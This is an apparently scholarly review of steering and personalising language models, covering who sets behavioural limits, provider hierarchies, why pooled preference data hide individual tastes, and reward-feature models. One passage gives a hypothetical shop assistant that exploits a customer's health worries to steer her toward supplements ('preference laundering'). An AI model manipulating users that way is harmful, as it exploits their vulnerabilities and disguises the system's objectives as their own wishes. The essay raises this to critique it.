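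There is a good reason, though, to leave general safety training out of steering. Ziems and colleagues describe steerability as conditional control, in which the output varies with the user, and contrast it with alignment that aims for one behaviour acceptable everywhere. General safety training belongs with the second, and sets limits within which people can then steer. If we also call setting those limits steering, it becomes hard to ask which of them a user may steer past.

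### Who makes it

Who sets the target is a more consequential question. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, distinguish the model provider, which makes a model available, the application provider, which builds a product on it, and the end-user, who types into the product. One company can be both kinds of provider, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. For a hospital's chatbot, the model provider might rule out advice on making poisons, the hospital might require plain language, and the patient might ask for short answers. Each choice moves the model towards a target, but someone who objects to one of them needs to know which party to complain to.

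A system that infers preferences automatically can add a target that nobody stated. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) contrast explicit signals, such as stated preferences and ratings, with implicit ones, such as cues in a conversation or patterns in someone's prompts, in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. A patient who types "explain it simply" has set a target. If the system instead simplifies everything from then on because it noticed her spelling mistakes, it is using a target that she didn't set and may never discover.

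Researchers also need a target, because they can't measure steering error without one. When nobody has requested anything, they have to ask the user what she wanted.

Miehling and colleagues write in their ethics statement that it isn't yet clear how the steering target should be specified, or by whom. They hope their toolkit can help clarify the decision. It can partly do so, because a benchmark can show how each possible target would affect a model, including some of the side effects. But a benchmark can't settle whether the hospital or the patient has the right to choose.

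### What may change, and what counts as success

Kirk and colleagues' 2023 paper separates three kinds of personalisation. In preference personalisation, the model adapts the manner of its replies, such as their length, formality or technicality. In knowledge personalisation, it retains and uses information about the person, and in value personalisation, it adapts to the person's values or ideology. A patient might want short answers, an assistant that remembers her diagnosis, and advice that respects her religious objection to a treatment. A provider can allow any one of these without the others, so she can't tell from a general permission to "steer" which ones are allowed.

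Once a provider decides that something may vary, it must also decide how far. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a model might express different political views, but only within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism even though it is a political view. Setting that limit is a policy choice, and a better definition of steering wouldn't make it easier.

Whether steering succeeds is partly a technical question. In one of their benchmarks, Miehling and colleagues increased the attention that a small Qwen model paid to the instructions in its prompt. The model followed instructions best at strengths of about 10 to 15, but the quality of its replies was lower at those strengths than without steering. At higher strengths, both declined. Whether a strength of 10 is a success depends on how much quality the user would give up for better instruction-following. Miehling and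 colleagues also warn of side effects on things that nobody thought to measure.

A person may also get what she asked for and later regret it. In their 2024 paper, Kirk and colleagues say they don't assume that personalisation leads to results the user would endorse on reflection. A student who wants finished homework and gets it has a steering error near zero, but may learn nothing. The model did well if success means satisfying the request. Judging it by the student's longer-term interests requires somebody to decide what those are, and the student may not welcome the help.

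### The case for personalisation within fixed limits

Gârbacea argues that users should be able to change much of a model's behaviour, within limits that no user can change. She begins with how a shared default fails people in the minority. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% want caveats, pooled training favours directness. A user who wants caveats and is also in the minority on formality and detail gets a model that suits her badly on all three. If three traits each split 60 to 40 independently, about 6% of people are in the minority on all three ($0.4^3$), and 78% on at least one ($1 - 0.6^3$).

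Gârbacea argues that personalisation would serve these people better without making the model worse for the majority. It would also spare them from repeating the same instructions. She calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That is true only if the system learns preferences correctly and one person's replies don't affect anyone else. The second condition fails for some behaviours, which is why she wants limits.

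She draws the line between behaviours whose effects fall mainly on the user and behaviours that affect other people or the truth of what the model says:

- Users may freely change style, tone, length, format, language register and the level of expertise that a reply assumes.
- Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users and emotionally charged conversations need safeguards. These include telling users what the system has learned about them and letting them correct it.
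- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harmful content or misinformation stay the same for everyone, whatever a user prefers.

This resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Kirk and colleagues (2024) suggest that it could permit personalisation that harms nobody else. They contrast it with the ideas of Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas, which together might require personal choices to also serve the common good. Some of those who disagree with Gârbacea would apply that stricter test.

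### Her answers to three objections

One objection to personalization is that people can't audit or regulate a model that behaves differently for everyone. Gârbacea replies that a system can adapt its style to each user while keeping the same standards of accuracy and safety. She adds that models already behave inconsistently across users and contexts.

Gârbacea's reply is convincing that the rules can be the same for everyone, but less convincing about how to check them. Twenty yes-or-no settings give more than a million versions of a model, and a safety limit that holds in one may fail in another. Samway and colleagues used system prompts to change the views models expressed on human rights, which shows how much one added instruction can do. The inconsistency of current models is also a reason to worry about auditing, rather than a reason to accept more variety. She does propose measures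 that would help, such as preference profiles that a person can read, independent audits, and teams that try to push a personalised model past its limits, but her answer depends on these working.

Another objection concerns filter bubbles, in which a system keeps giving people views they already hold. Gârbacea accepts that language models could make this worse than recommender systems do, because they also analyse and summarise the information for the reader. But she argues that pooled training carries the opposite risk of making everyone's opinions more alike. She cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This is a reason to worry about the models people used, but it doesn't show that personalised models would have preserved the writers' opinions, because the research didn't compare pooled and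 personalised models.

Her remedy is to satisfy the user's preferences as far as possible while maintaining a minimum diversity of viewpoints. She gives no formula, but the idea can be written as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y, u)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi, u) \ge d$$

where $r(x, y, u)$ is how much user $u$ likes reply $y$, $D$ measures the diversity of views that the policy $\pi$ shows this user, and $d$ is the minimum. If $d$ is zero, the constraint does nothing. If $d$ is high, a reader who wants one side of an argument can't have it. Gârbacea points out that many people would prefer not to live in a filter bubble, so the system could learn that wish too. But the people most at risk may have no such wish. For them, either the provider imposes $d$, which makes it a common standard, or the user can switch it off, and it no longer protects them.

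The objection about manipulation is harder to answer. A model with information about a person's values and emotional weaknesses could find the argument most likely to persuade them. It could also gradually change what they want. Suppose a shop's AI assistant has data showing that a customer worries about her health, and it keeps mentioning supplements. After some months she asks for them herself, and her history now shows a genuine preference for supplements. Gârbacea calls this preference laundering, because the system's objectives end up looking like the user's own.

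Gârbacea replies that forcing everyone to use a model built for the majority is also manipulation, through homogenisation. This defines manipulation too broadly. A pooled model tends to influence people in the same direction, so researchers can test for that influence and report it. Influence tailored to one customer is much harder for outsiders to detect, and it uses information the system holds about that customer's weaknesses. Gârbacea's practical proposals are stronger than this reply. She wants users to be able to inspect, correct and delete their profiles, and to overrule anything the system has inferred. These rights would help when a system has learned the wrong thing, but they would help less when a company profits from the influence, and for that problem she calls for outside auditors and new regulation.

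### The case for common standards

Kirk and colleagues see benefits in personalisation as well as risks, and they don't argue for a single standard for everything. But the risks they list can support a stronger objection than the ones Gârbacea answers, because some arise from behaviours she would let users change freely.

A warm tone, for example, may be harmless when someone wants help with a spreadsheet but harmful when a lonely person talks to the system every night. Kirk and colleagues (2024) warn that more empathetic conversations may lead people to treat a model as human, form unhealthy attachments and reveal more about themselves. They cite a study in which personalising a digital assistant made people more willing to disclose personal information, and reports of users falling in love with companion chatbots. Gârbacea's safeguards for vulnerable users would cover the lonely person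 only if the system or somebody else recognises that she is vulnerable.

Fixed rules on accuracy also leave a model free to choose which facts to mention. Suppose a finding in a pathology report makes cancer four times as likely, though most people who have it never develop cancer. A model adapted to an anxious patient might give only the second fact, and one adapted to a blunt patient might give only the first. The patients would then have quite different ideas of their risk. A common standard could require both facts and let the model adapt the wording. Kirk and colleagues' 2023 framework allows for such a rule, since it includes requirements as well as restrictions. One example is a requirement to present several viewpoints on a contested question such as whether to legalise cannabis.

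Small effects can also add up. One person reading a slightly slanted news summary does little harm to anyone else, but if millions of people read summaries slanted in different directions, they may find it harder to agree on what happened, even though no single conversation broke a rule against harming others. This is the best reason for a standard stricter than Mill's. The evidence is indirect, however, because Kirk and colleagues reason largely by analogy with social media, search engines and recommender systems. They also don't rank the risks they list by probability or severity.

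Common standards may also be fairer than they first appear. A personalised system still needs a starting point for new users, and the people whose preferences differ most from it have to correct it most. Kirk and colleagues worry that minority communities will bear this burden, and that people who can't afford the better systems will miss the benefits. Improving the default would help these people before they have given any feedback. No default suits everyone, so Gârbacea's argument still stands, but developers shouldn't treat personalisation as a substitute for a better default.

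### Limiting what a system infers

The case for restricting unrequested inference is stronger than the case for giving everyone the same style, because a person can knowingly choose a formal style but can't consent to a guess she doesn't know about. Kirk and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a system that turned people's remarks into numerical profiles of their values. It treated "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence. It also treated a remark about forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed as a sign that the speaker valued power and conformity, which many parents would dispute.

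Guesses can also be accurate but unwelcome. Gârbacea notes that political views, health conditions, finances and sexual orientation can be predicted from apparently innocent preferences about style and content. A patient who has never mentioned an illness to her chatbot may not want it to infer one.

A wrong guess may also prevent its own correction. Suppose a system infers that a patient dislikes detail and gives her only short answers. She rates some of them well, which seems to confirm the guess. She never sees a detailed answer, so she can't show that she would prefer one. Recommender systems have the same difficulty, known as the missing-ratings problem, because people rate only what the system shows them.

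Asking people directly also has problems. Kirk and colleagues expect implicit signals to make profiling and invasions of privacy more likely, but they expect explicit ratings to reinforce selection bias more. Ratings also take effort, and users who provide them are doing unpaid work for the company. Inferring preferences can also be convenient for users. Few people would object if a chatbot replied in Spanish to a question in Spanish.

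A complete ban on inference therefore makes little sense. DeepMind's Sparrow, an earlier dialogue system, had a rule against making assumptions about the user, but any model that responds to the wording of a prompt is using some information about the writer. A more workable rule would let the system respond to cues within a conversation, but require it to ask before storing an inferred trait or applying it in later conversations. It would also bar the system from inferring sensitive traits unless the user requests it. Gârbacea's suggestion that a system should ask when it is unsure about a preference fits this rule but doesn't go far enough, because a system can infer with high confidence something the user would rather keep private.

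### Who draws the limits

Kirk and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which each party can restrict the choices of those below it. In the 2023 version, the model provider must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. The model provider or the application provider may then add its own restrictions and requirements, and the end-user decides the rest. They also suggest that the model's response should depend on which limit a request breaks. The model would mostly refuse requests for illegal content, but it might give a warning or offer support when a request breaks a company's own rule.

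The 2024 version expresses the user's freedom as an overlap. If $C$ is the set of behaviours that the model is capable of, $L$ the set that the law permits and $O$ the set that the organisation allows, the user can choose from

$$Z = C \cap L \cap O$$

When a separate business builds the product, $O$ contains only what both the model provider and the business allow. If the provider permits sarcasm but the hospital doesn't, the patient can't have a sarcastic chatbot, even though sarcasm is legal and the model is good at it. Adding another organisation to the chain can only shrink $Z$ or leave it unchanged.

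The provider of a widely used model therefore has a great deal of power, which Kirk and colleagues call both an opportunity and a threat. One provider might permit a model with far-left or far-right values, while another allows only centrist positions. A user who dislikes the limits can switch providers if a good alternative exists, but a patient can't easily change which provider her hospital's chatbot uses.

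OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, follows a similar pattern. It states that OpenAI wants users to have as much freedom to customise the assistant as is safe and feasible. It distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers (the people and businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can override. OpenAI describes a fairly small set of these hard rules, most of them prohibitions, and a larger set of defaults. For example, a hard rule prohibits the model from helping a user make a bomb. If a user asks the model to roast him, however, it should generally do so, because his request outranks the default policy against abuse.

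OpenAI's scheme differs from Kirk and colleagues' mainly in who sets the fixed limits. Kirk and colleagues use law to set the limits that no provider may relax, while OpenAI writes its own hard rules and so decides what its users and business customers can never change, subject to any further limits in law. A ranking of instructions also doesn't by itself determine how much weight to give a preference that the system has only inferred.

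OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an 18 August update to the rules that clarified, among other things, which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers and how models should handle false premises. The rules for teenagers depend on the user's age, which a system has to know or estimate, so protecting young people may require the kind of inference that privacy advocates want to restrict. There is a strong case for allowing this inference as an exception, though the user is unlikely to have requested it.

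In all these arrangements, ordinary users choose only among the options that others leave open. Ziems and colleagues argue that communities should have more say in how models behave, but that most developers have little incentive to share control. They point to projects that work differently. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, involves communities at every stage from collecting data to training models. In BigScience, more than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, and publicly documented how they made their decisions. Such projects are difficult to coordinate, and it can be unclear who is accountable for the result. A community that trains its own model becomes the model provider in Kirk and colleagues' scheme, so it must decide what its users may not change.

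## What pooled preference data reveal about individuals

Adapting a model to each user requires finding out what each user prefers. Developers' existing preference data usually don't record who made which choice, and without that record, no number of comparisons can in general show what an individual wants.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question directly or cautiously. Of all its users, 60% choose the direct answer 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 10% of the time. If a developer pools one choice from each person, the share of direct choices is

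$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 58% preference for the direct answer means that its reward is $\ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$ higher than the other answer's. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the direct answer $\sigma(0.32/0.1) \approx 96\%$ of the time.

The direct users' own reward gap is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and the cautious users' is $-\ln 9 \approx -2.2$. The pooled gap corresponds to a mild preference that nobody has, and it has the wrong sign for 40% of users. A model trained only on the cautious users' choices would almost always give them the cautious answer, while the pooled model does so 4% of the time.

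### One pooled rate, many possible populations

The developer would see the same 58% if there were no groups and every user chose the direct answer 58% of the time. The rate would also be 58% if 16% of users always chose the direct answer and the other 84% had no preference and chose at random, so that half of them picked it.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly which populations fit a given rate. Let a person's leaning be their chance of choosing the direct answer minus their chance of choosing the cautious one, which is 0.8 for the direct users and −0.8 for the cautious ones. The pooled rate reveals the average leaning $\mu$, here 0.16. It doesn't reveal $\tau$, the variance of the leaning between people, or $\alpha$, the share of responses in which people would rather not choose. Any combination is possible as long as

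$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

At a pooled rate of 58%, $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 0.84, and $\tau$ anything from 0 to 0.97.

Asking each person the same question twice narrows this down, because the two answers agree with probability $(1 + \mu^2 + \tau)/2$, which rises with $\tau$, the variance between people.

| Population | Direct choices, pooled | One person's two choices agree | Two people's choices agree |
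|---|---|---|---|
| 60% choose directly 90% of the time, 40% do so 10% of the time | 58% | 82% | 51% |
| Everyone chooses directly 58% of the time | 58% | 51% | 51% |
| 16% always choose directly, 84% have no preference | 58% | 58% | 51% |

In the mixed population, people asked the same question twice give the same answer again far more often than they agree with each other, which indicates lasting differences in taste. However, repeating questions doesn't show how many people have no preference. Someone who chooses the direct answer 58% of the time may lean slightly towards it or may usually be guessing. To distinguish these cases, the developer also has to offer a "no preference" button.

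The calculation assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make their tastes look more stable than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the proofs. Some lasting differences between people also aren't differences in taste. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a model in which some users are attentive and others casual, and a casual user's choices may differ from everyone else's only because they are noisier.

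Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate how much people's rewards vary by training a model to jointly predict pairs of choices that the same person made. The two choices can be about different prompts, so developers don't have to repeat questions word for word. The researchers also prove that a broad class of standard estimators can't consistently estimate this variation from anonymous data.

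In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) write that recording which person made each choice is a small extra requirement, since an identifier needn't reveal who the person is. They illustrate the benefit with a game in which a player picks an answer and then meets a random user. In the mixed population, the player does best by always picking the direct answer, which matches the user's choice 58% of the time. If the player knows the user's group before picking, the rate rises to 90%. In the population where everyone picks the direct answer 58% of the time, knowing the user doesn't improve the rate.

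### Can more comparisons, or more assumptions, replace the link?

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that when each person makes only one choice, even the pattern across many pairs of answers may not reveal the groups. The paper assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style. Suppose half the users have weights $w$ and the other half have the opposite weights, $-w$. If the first half choose one answer with probability $\sigma(z)$, the second half choose it with probability $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, so the pooled rate is 50% for every pair, as it would be if no one had any preferences.

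The same identity applies to the 60/40 example if the two groups have exactly opposite tastes:

$$0.6\,\sigma(z) + 0.4\,\sigma(-z) = 0.2\,\sigma(z) + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The right-hand side describes a population in which 20% of people share the direct users' tastes and 80% choose at random. Its pooled rates match those of the mixed population on every pair, so adding new pairs doesn't help distinguish the two populations.

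Offering three answers distinguishes the two populations. Suppose the third answer is halfway between direct and cautious, and its reward is halfway between theirs. In the mixed population, most people prefer one end or the other, and 23% choose the middle answer. In the population where 80% choose at random, 31% choose it. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three from each of infinitely many users is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires linear rewards, responses whose features vary enough in every direction, and weights that are unrelated to which responses people see. It also excludes distributions with very heavy tails.

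When a person chooses one answer from three, the choice gives two comparisons by the same person, which is a small amount of user-linked data. Each InstructGPT contractor's ranking of four to nine responses gave more. Fitting a single reward model to the separate pairs does not use the fact that they came from the same person.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. Their method alternates between estimating which personality each user has and training a model for each personality. For the two opposite personalities, it predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when users chose between two options. Accuracy rose to 58.4% for both when users chose among three, still well below the 76.0% and 77.3% reached by models trained with the users' true personalities known.

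Anonymous pairs can sometimes be sufficient under stronger assumptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if a population has exactly two types, each following the Bradley–Terry model, the pooled rates for at least five items almost always determine both types' scores and their shares of the population. The number five is plausible because five items give ten pairwise rates for nine unknowns (four score gaps for each type and one share), while four items give only six rates for seven unknowns.

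"Almost always" excludes rare special cases, such as the 60/40 population with exactly opposite tastes. Real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites. But the proof assumes that the pooled rates are known perfectly, and most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had only one label. Also, nobody knows in advance that there are exactly two types.

Even when these methods succeed, they recover the make-up of the population but not who belongs to which group. A developer who learns that 40% of users are cautious still needs at least one choice from a particular patient, or some other information about her, to guess whether she is one of them. Chidambaram and colleagues calculate that finding one person's weights without relying on anyone else's would require at least as many different comparisons from that person as there are weights, which is impractical for a detailed reward model.

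### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include a person's identity, the day of the week, lapses of attention, and instructions for some annotators to judge helpfulness and others to judge harmlessness.

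They prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of response $a$ is the average probability that people choose it over the other responses:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a finite set of responses and $p(a, b)$ is the pooled rate at which people choose $a$ over $b$. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear. It also assumes that the reward model can give any response any score and that training includes a small penalty on large scores. The theorem concerns only the order of the responses, not the size of the gaps between their scores.

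With two answers, the Borda count favours the one that people choose more often, but adding a third answer can reverse their order. Suppose the chatbot can also write an answer so hedged that it never reaches a conclusion. The direct users never choose the hedged answer. The cautious users choose it over the direct answer 75% of the time, but choose the cautious answer over the hedged one 75% of the time. The direct answer then wins 58% of its comparisons with the cautious answer and 70% of those with the hedged one, an average of 64%. The cautious answer wins 42% of its comparisons with the direct answer and 90% of those with the hedged one, an average of 66%. The reward model now ranks the cautious answer first, even though people's preferences between the direct and cautious answers haven't changed.

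The order also depends on how often the developer samples each response. In this example, if the hedged answer made up a quarter of the sampled responses instead of a third, the direct answer would come first again. Collecting more data doesn't remove this effect. Shirali and colleagues looked for it in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, after estimating how much different political groups liked each option. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. These were survey options rather than chatbot replies.

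Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can gain from lying about their preferences under the Borda count, and so can annotators. If the direct users pretended to prefer the hedged answer to the cautious one, the cautious answer's average would fall from 66% to 36%, and the direct answer would win. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group of chatbot users might.

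Many researchers would like the reward model to reflect the average of people's rewards instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as this average if hidden context shifts the value of each response independently and with the same distribution, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. These assumptions fit random lapses of attention better than conflicts between people's interests. In their example, most users of a chatbot that advises students on college applications are well off and find information about a grant for low-income students slightly annoying. The chatbot therefore learns to say less about the grant, even though the minority who need the information lose far more than the majority gain.

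Strong feelings in a minority can have the same effect in the 60/40 population. If the cautious users chose the direct answer only 1% of the time, their reward gap would be −4.6, and the average gap over all users would be

$$0.6 \times 2.2 - 0.4 \times 4.6 \approx -0.5$$

The cautious answer now has the higher average reward, but 54% of pooled choices still favour the direct one. If every person chose the direct answer 54% of the time, the direct answer would have the higher average reward, so no method can tell from the pooled rate alone which answer does. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous relation between rewards and choices. *The Sign Estimator* describes the resulting bias as too much weight on weak preferences and too little on strong ones.

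Recording who made each choice only partly solves this problem, because choices reveal the size of a reward gap only relative to the noise in choosing. As *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains, multiplying the gap and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone who chooses the direct answer 90% of the time may have a strong preference but choose carelessly, or may choose carefully with only a slight preference. Data on individuals can show which answer each person favours, but comparing how much different people care requires a further assumption.

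Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset with half its labels for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. One version of the model attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context, meaning factors that affect the labels but aren't in the model's input. The figure was 11% with only helpfulness labels and 23% with only harmlessness labels. Developers can use this measure to detect when a single score conceals a conflict. The method can work from anonymous comparisons only by assuming a particular form for the distribution of scores, and it doesn't show which person holds which view.

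### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem against pooled training. The theorem is about rules that combine individual rankings into one collective ranking. When there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of individual rankings:

- The collective ranking is transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
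- No single person's ranking always decides the result.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how people order those two.

The Borda count violates the last condition, which is why the hedged answer could reverse the order of the other two.

Arrow's theorem assumes that everyone's complete ranking is already known, so it doesn't explain why pooled data fail to identify individuals. It also doesn't apply to the original choice between a direct and a cautious answer, because majority rule meets all four conditions when there are only two options. If each user can have a different model, styles don't need a collective ranking, though shared rules and defaults still require a collective choice.

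Gârbacea acknowledges that the conditions of Arrow's theorem don't carry over directly to preference training, which fits continuous rewards instead of combining rankings. She draws a more modest lesson, that every way of combining conflicting preferences involves a value judgement. A closer connection comes from Shirali and colleagues, who use a version of the theorem in one of their proofs that anonymous data can't reveal the ranking by average reward.

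### Why developers still pool

Pooled data can reveal a good deal about individuals when people agree. Suppose 95% of users' pooled choices favour a correct drug dose over a wrong one. Then at most 10% of users can choose the wrong dose at least half the time, because a larger share would push the pooled error rate above 5%. If only 58% of choices go against the cautious answer, up to 84% of users could choose it at least half the time. Judgements of accuracy and clarity are often closer to the drug example, and the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of new labellers almost as well as those of the labellers they were trained on.

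Some of the remaining disagreement is noise. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the difference between how well a pooled model predicts choices and how consistent individuals are. They estimate from survey research, not from preference data, that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. People are less consistent when they don't care much about a question or when the two responses are very similar.

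In the population where everyone chooses the direct answer 58% of the time, about 7% of users would pick the cautious answer three times in a row by chance ($0.42^3$). A system that mistook this noise for taste and labelled them as cautious would serve them slightly worse than the pooled model did. Barreto and colleagues similarly conclude from learning theory that when users agree, a model that can distinguish between them will generally need more examples to perform as well as one that cannot.

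When the aim is one model for everybody, pooling can also come close to the average reward, even if people's tastes conflict. Shirali and colleagues simulated users who wanted long, short or medium-length text and trained a reward model on their anonymous choices. The model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons. Using only the choices on which all three types of user agreed raised this to 93.9%.

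Pooled data are most useful when the system knows nothing about a person. For a new user in the 60/40 population, the direct answer is the best first guess. But the pooled rate doesn't show how much the system should learn from her first choice. If she picks the cautious answer, she has a 79% chance of picking it again in the mixed population, but only a 42% chance in the population where everyone chooses alike.

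## Learning a shared set of reward features and a few weights for each person

A system can learn more from a new user's first choice if it already knows how people tend to differ. One approach is to let the whole population supply the dimensions of taste, such as how technical or how warm an answer is, so that each person supplies only a position on them. Three research groups built nearly the same model on this idea at about the same time. Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call it low-rank reward modelling, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. In all three, the reward for user $u$ is

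$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x, y)$$

The function $\phi$, which is the same for everyone, computes $d$ numbers, called reward features, from a prompt and a response. The user weights $w_u$ are $d$ numbers that represent how much user $u$ cares about each feature, and a negative weight means she prefers less of it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that she prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(w_u \cdot \Delta)$, where $\Delta = \phi(x, y_1) - \phi(x, y_2)$ is the difference between the two responses' features.

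One feature, directness, is enough for the population of direct and cautious users. If the two answers differ by 1 on this feature, the direct users have a weight of 2.2 and the cautious users have a weight of −2.2. A pooled model has to give everyone the same weight.

The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict a person's opinion of a film from other people's ratings. A film recommender can store a few numbers for every film. Bose and colleagues point out that this is impossible for text, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the number of possible texts has more than 9,000 digits. The features therefore have to come from a network that can compute them for any response, including one nobody has rated.

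### Learning the features and weights together

The first step is to collect user-linked choices. Training then adjusts the feature network and every training user's weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\phi,\,\{w_u\}} \sum_u \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(w_u \cdot [\phi(x, y^+) - \phi(x, y^-)]\big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response that user $u$ chose and $y^-$ the one she rejected. When a new person arrives, the developer freezes $\phi$ and fits only her weights to a few of her choices. A language model can then use her reward to write or select responses.

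Learning the features is the hard part, because the formula multiplies two unknowns and training can settle on a poor combination. Shenfeld and colleagues first arrange the choices in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the few patterns that best reproduce the grid, and start training from those. Starting from random numbers instead made the quality of the result vary much more from run to run. The method needs many people to judge the same pairs, and few datasets include such judgments.

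Fitting a new person's weights is easier because, with $\phi$ fixed, it is ordinary logistic regression, where training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local optimum.

The learned features have no names, and their meaning isn't fixed. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the rewards unchanged, and so does replacing "technical" and "warm" with "technical plus warm" and "technical minus warm", if the weights change to match. This makes it harder to give users a profile they can read and correct. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the responses at either end of the main directions of variation. The resulting labels, such as informal versus formal, resembled some of the traits used to create the data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) addresses the same problem by separating the preferences users share from those on which they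 differ, and analysing each part.

### One choice and one update

Suppose the first feature measures how technical an explanation is and the second how warm it is. The population's average weights are (0.5, 0), so people on the whole like some technical detail and are neutral about warmth. A new patient starts with these weights. She sees two explanations of her pathology report and picks the one that is one unit less technical and one unit warmer, so $\Delta = (-1, 1)$. The model had given that choice a probability of

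$$\sigma\big(0.5 \times (-1) + 0 \times 1\big) = \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$$

A gradient step changes the weights in the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of her choice. With step size $\eta = 1$, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot \Delta)\big)\,\Delta = (0.5,\, 0) + 0.62 \times (-1,\, 1) = (-0.12,\, 0.62)$$

The model now assigns the same choice a probability of $\sigma(0.12 + 0.62) \approx 0.68$. The step was fairly large because the choice was unexpected. If she had picked the more technical explanation, which had a predicted probability of 0.62, the factor would have been 0.38 instead of 0.62.

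One choice can't show whether she disliked the technical detail or liked the warmth, so the update splits the credit equally. It also leaves the model's predictions for some other comparisons unchanged. For example, if an explanation is both more technical and warmer than its rival, so that $\Delta = (1, 1)$, the model gives it a 62% chance of being chosen both before and after the update.

The weights also need a limit. Without one, repeated steps on this single choice would increase them forever, because larger weights always make the choice look more certain. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. This keeps them finite, but they can still be extreme. The weights that best fit the patient's one choice are (0, 1), which ignore technical detail entirely.

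Shenfeld and colleagues instead penalise large weights, which pulls a new user towards (0, 0), meaning no preference. Pulling her towards the population's average seems better, since that is the best guess before she has chosen anything. Two later methods refine the starting point. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns shared starting weights that can be adapted to a new user in a few steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a distribution for each user from her choices and derives her weights from it. The distribution can represent the remaining uncertainty about her preferences.

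### Why a few choices can be enough

With two features, the system has to estimate two numbers about the patient, instead of learning from scratch how explanations differ. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each simulated user, each model needed more than 500 of that user's choices to reach full performance. PReF matched that performance with about a twenty-fifth as much data.

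Learning a person's weights can take more comparisons when there are more features. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, including its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also appeared in the prompt. That gives $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible users. A choice between two responses can at best halve the number of users who fit, so identifying one exactly takes at least 13 choices. Useful predictions can take fewer, because most comparisons don't depend on every property.

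The features were trained on choices by 60 simulated raters, and the model was then adapted to 500 new users. The table shows how often a version with 32 learned features correctly predicted the new users' choices. A pooled reward model predicted 62.6% of those choices correctly.

| Choices from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

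With five choices or fewer, the personalised model did worse than the pooled one. Starting from the population's average weights and moving away from them slowly would presumably have avoided this. The paper doesn't explain the sudden improvement between five and ten choices.

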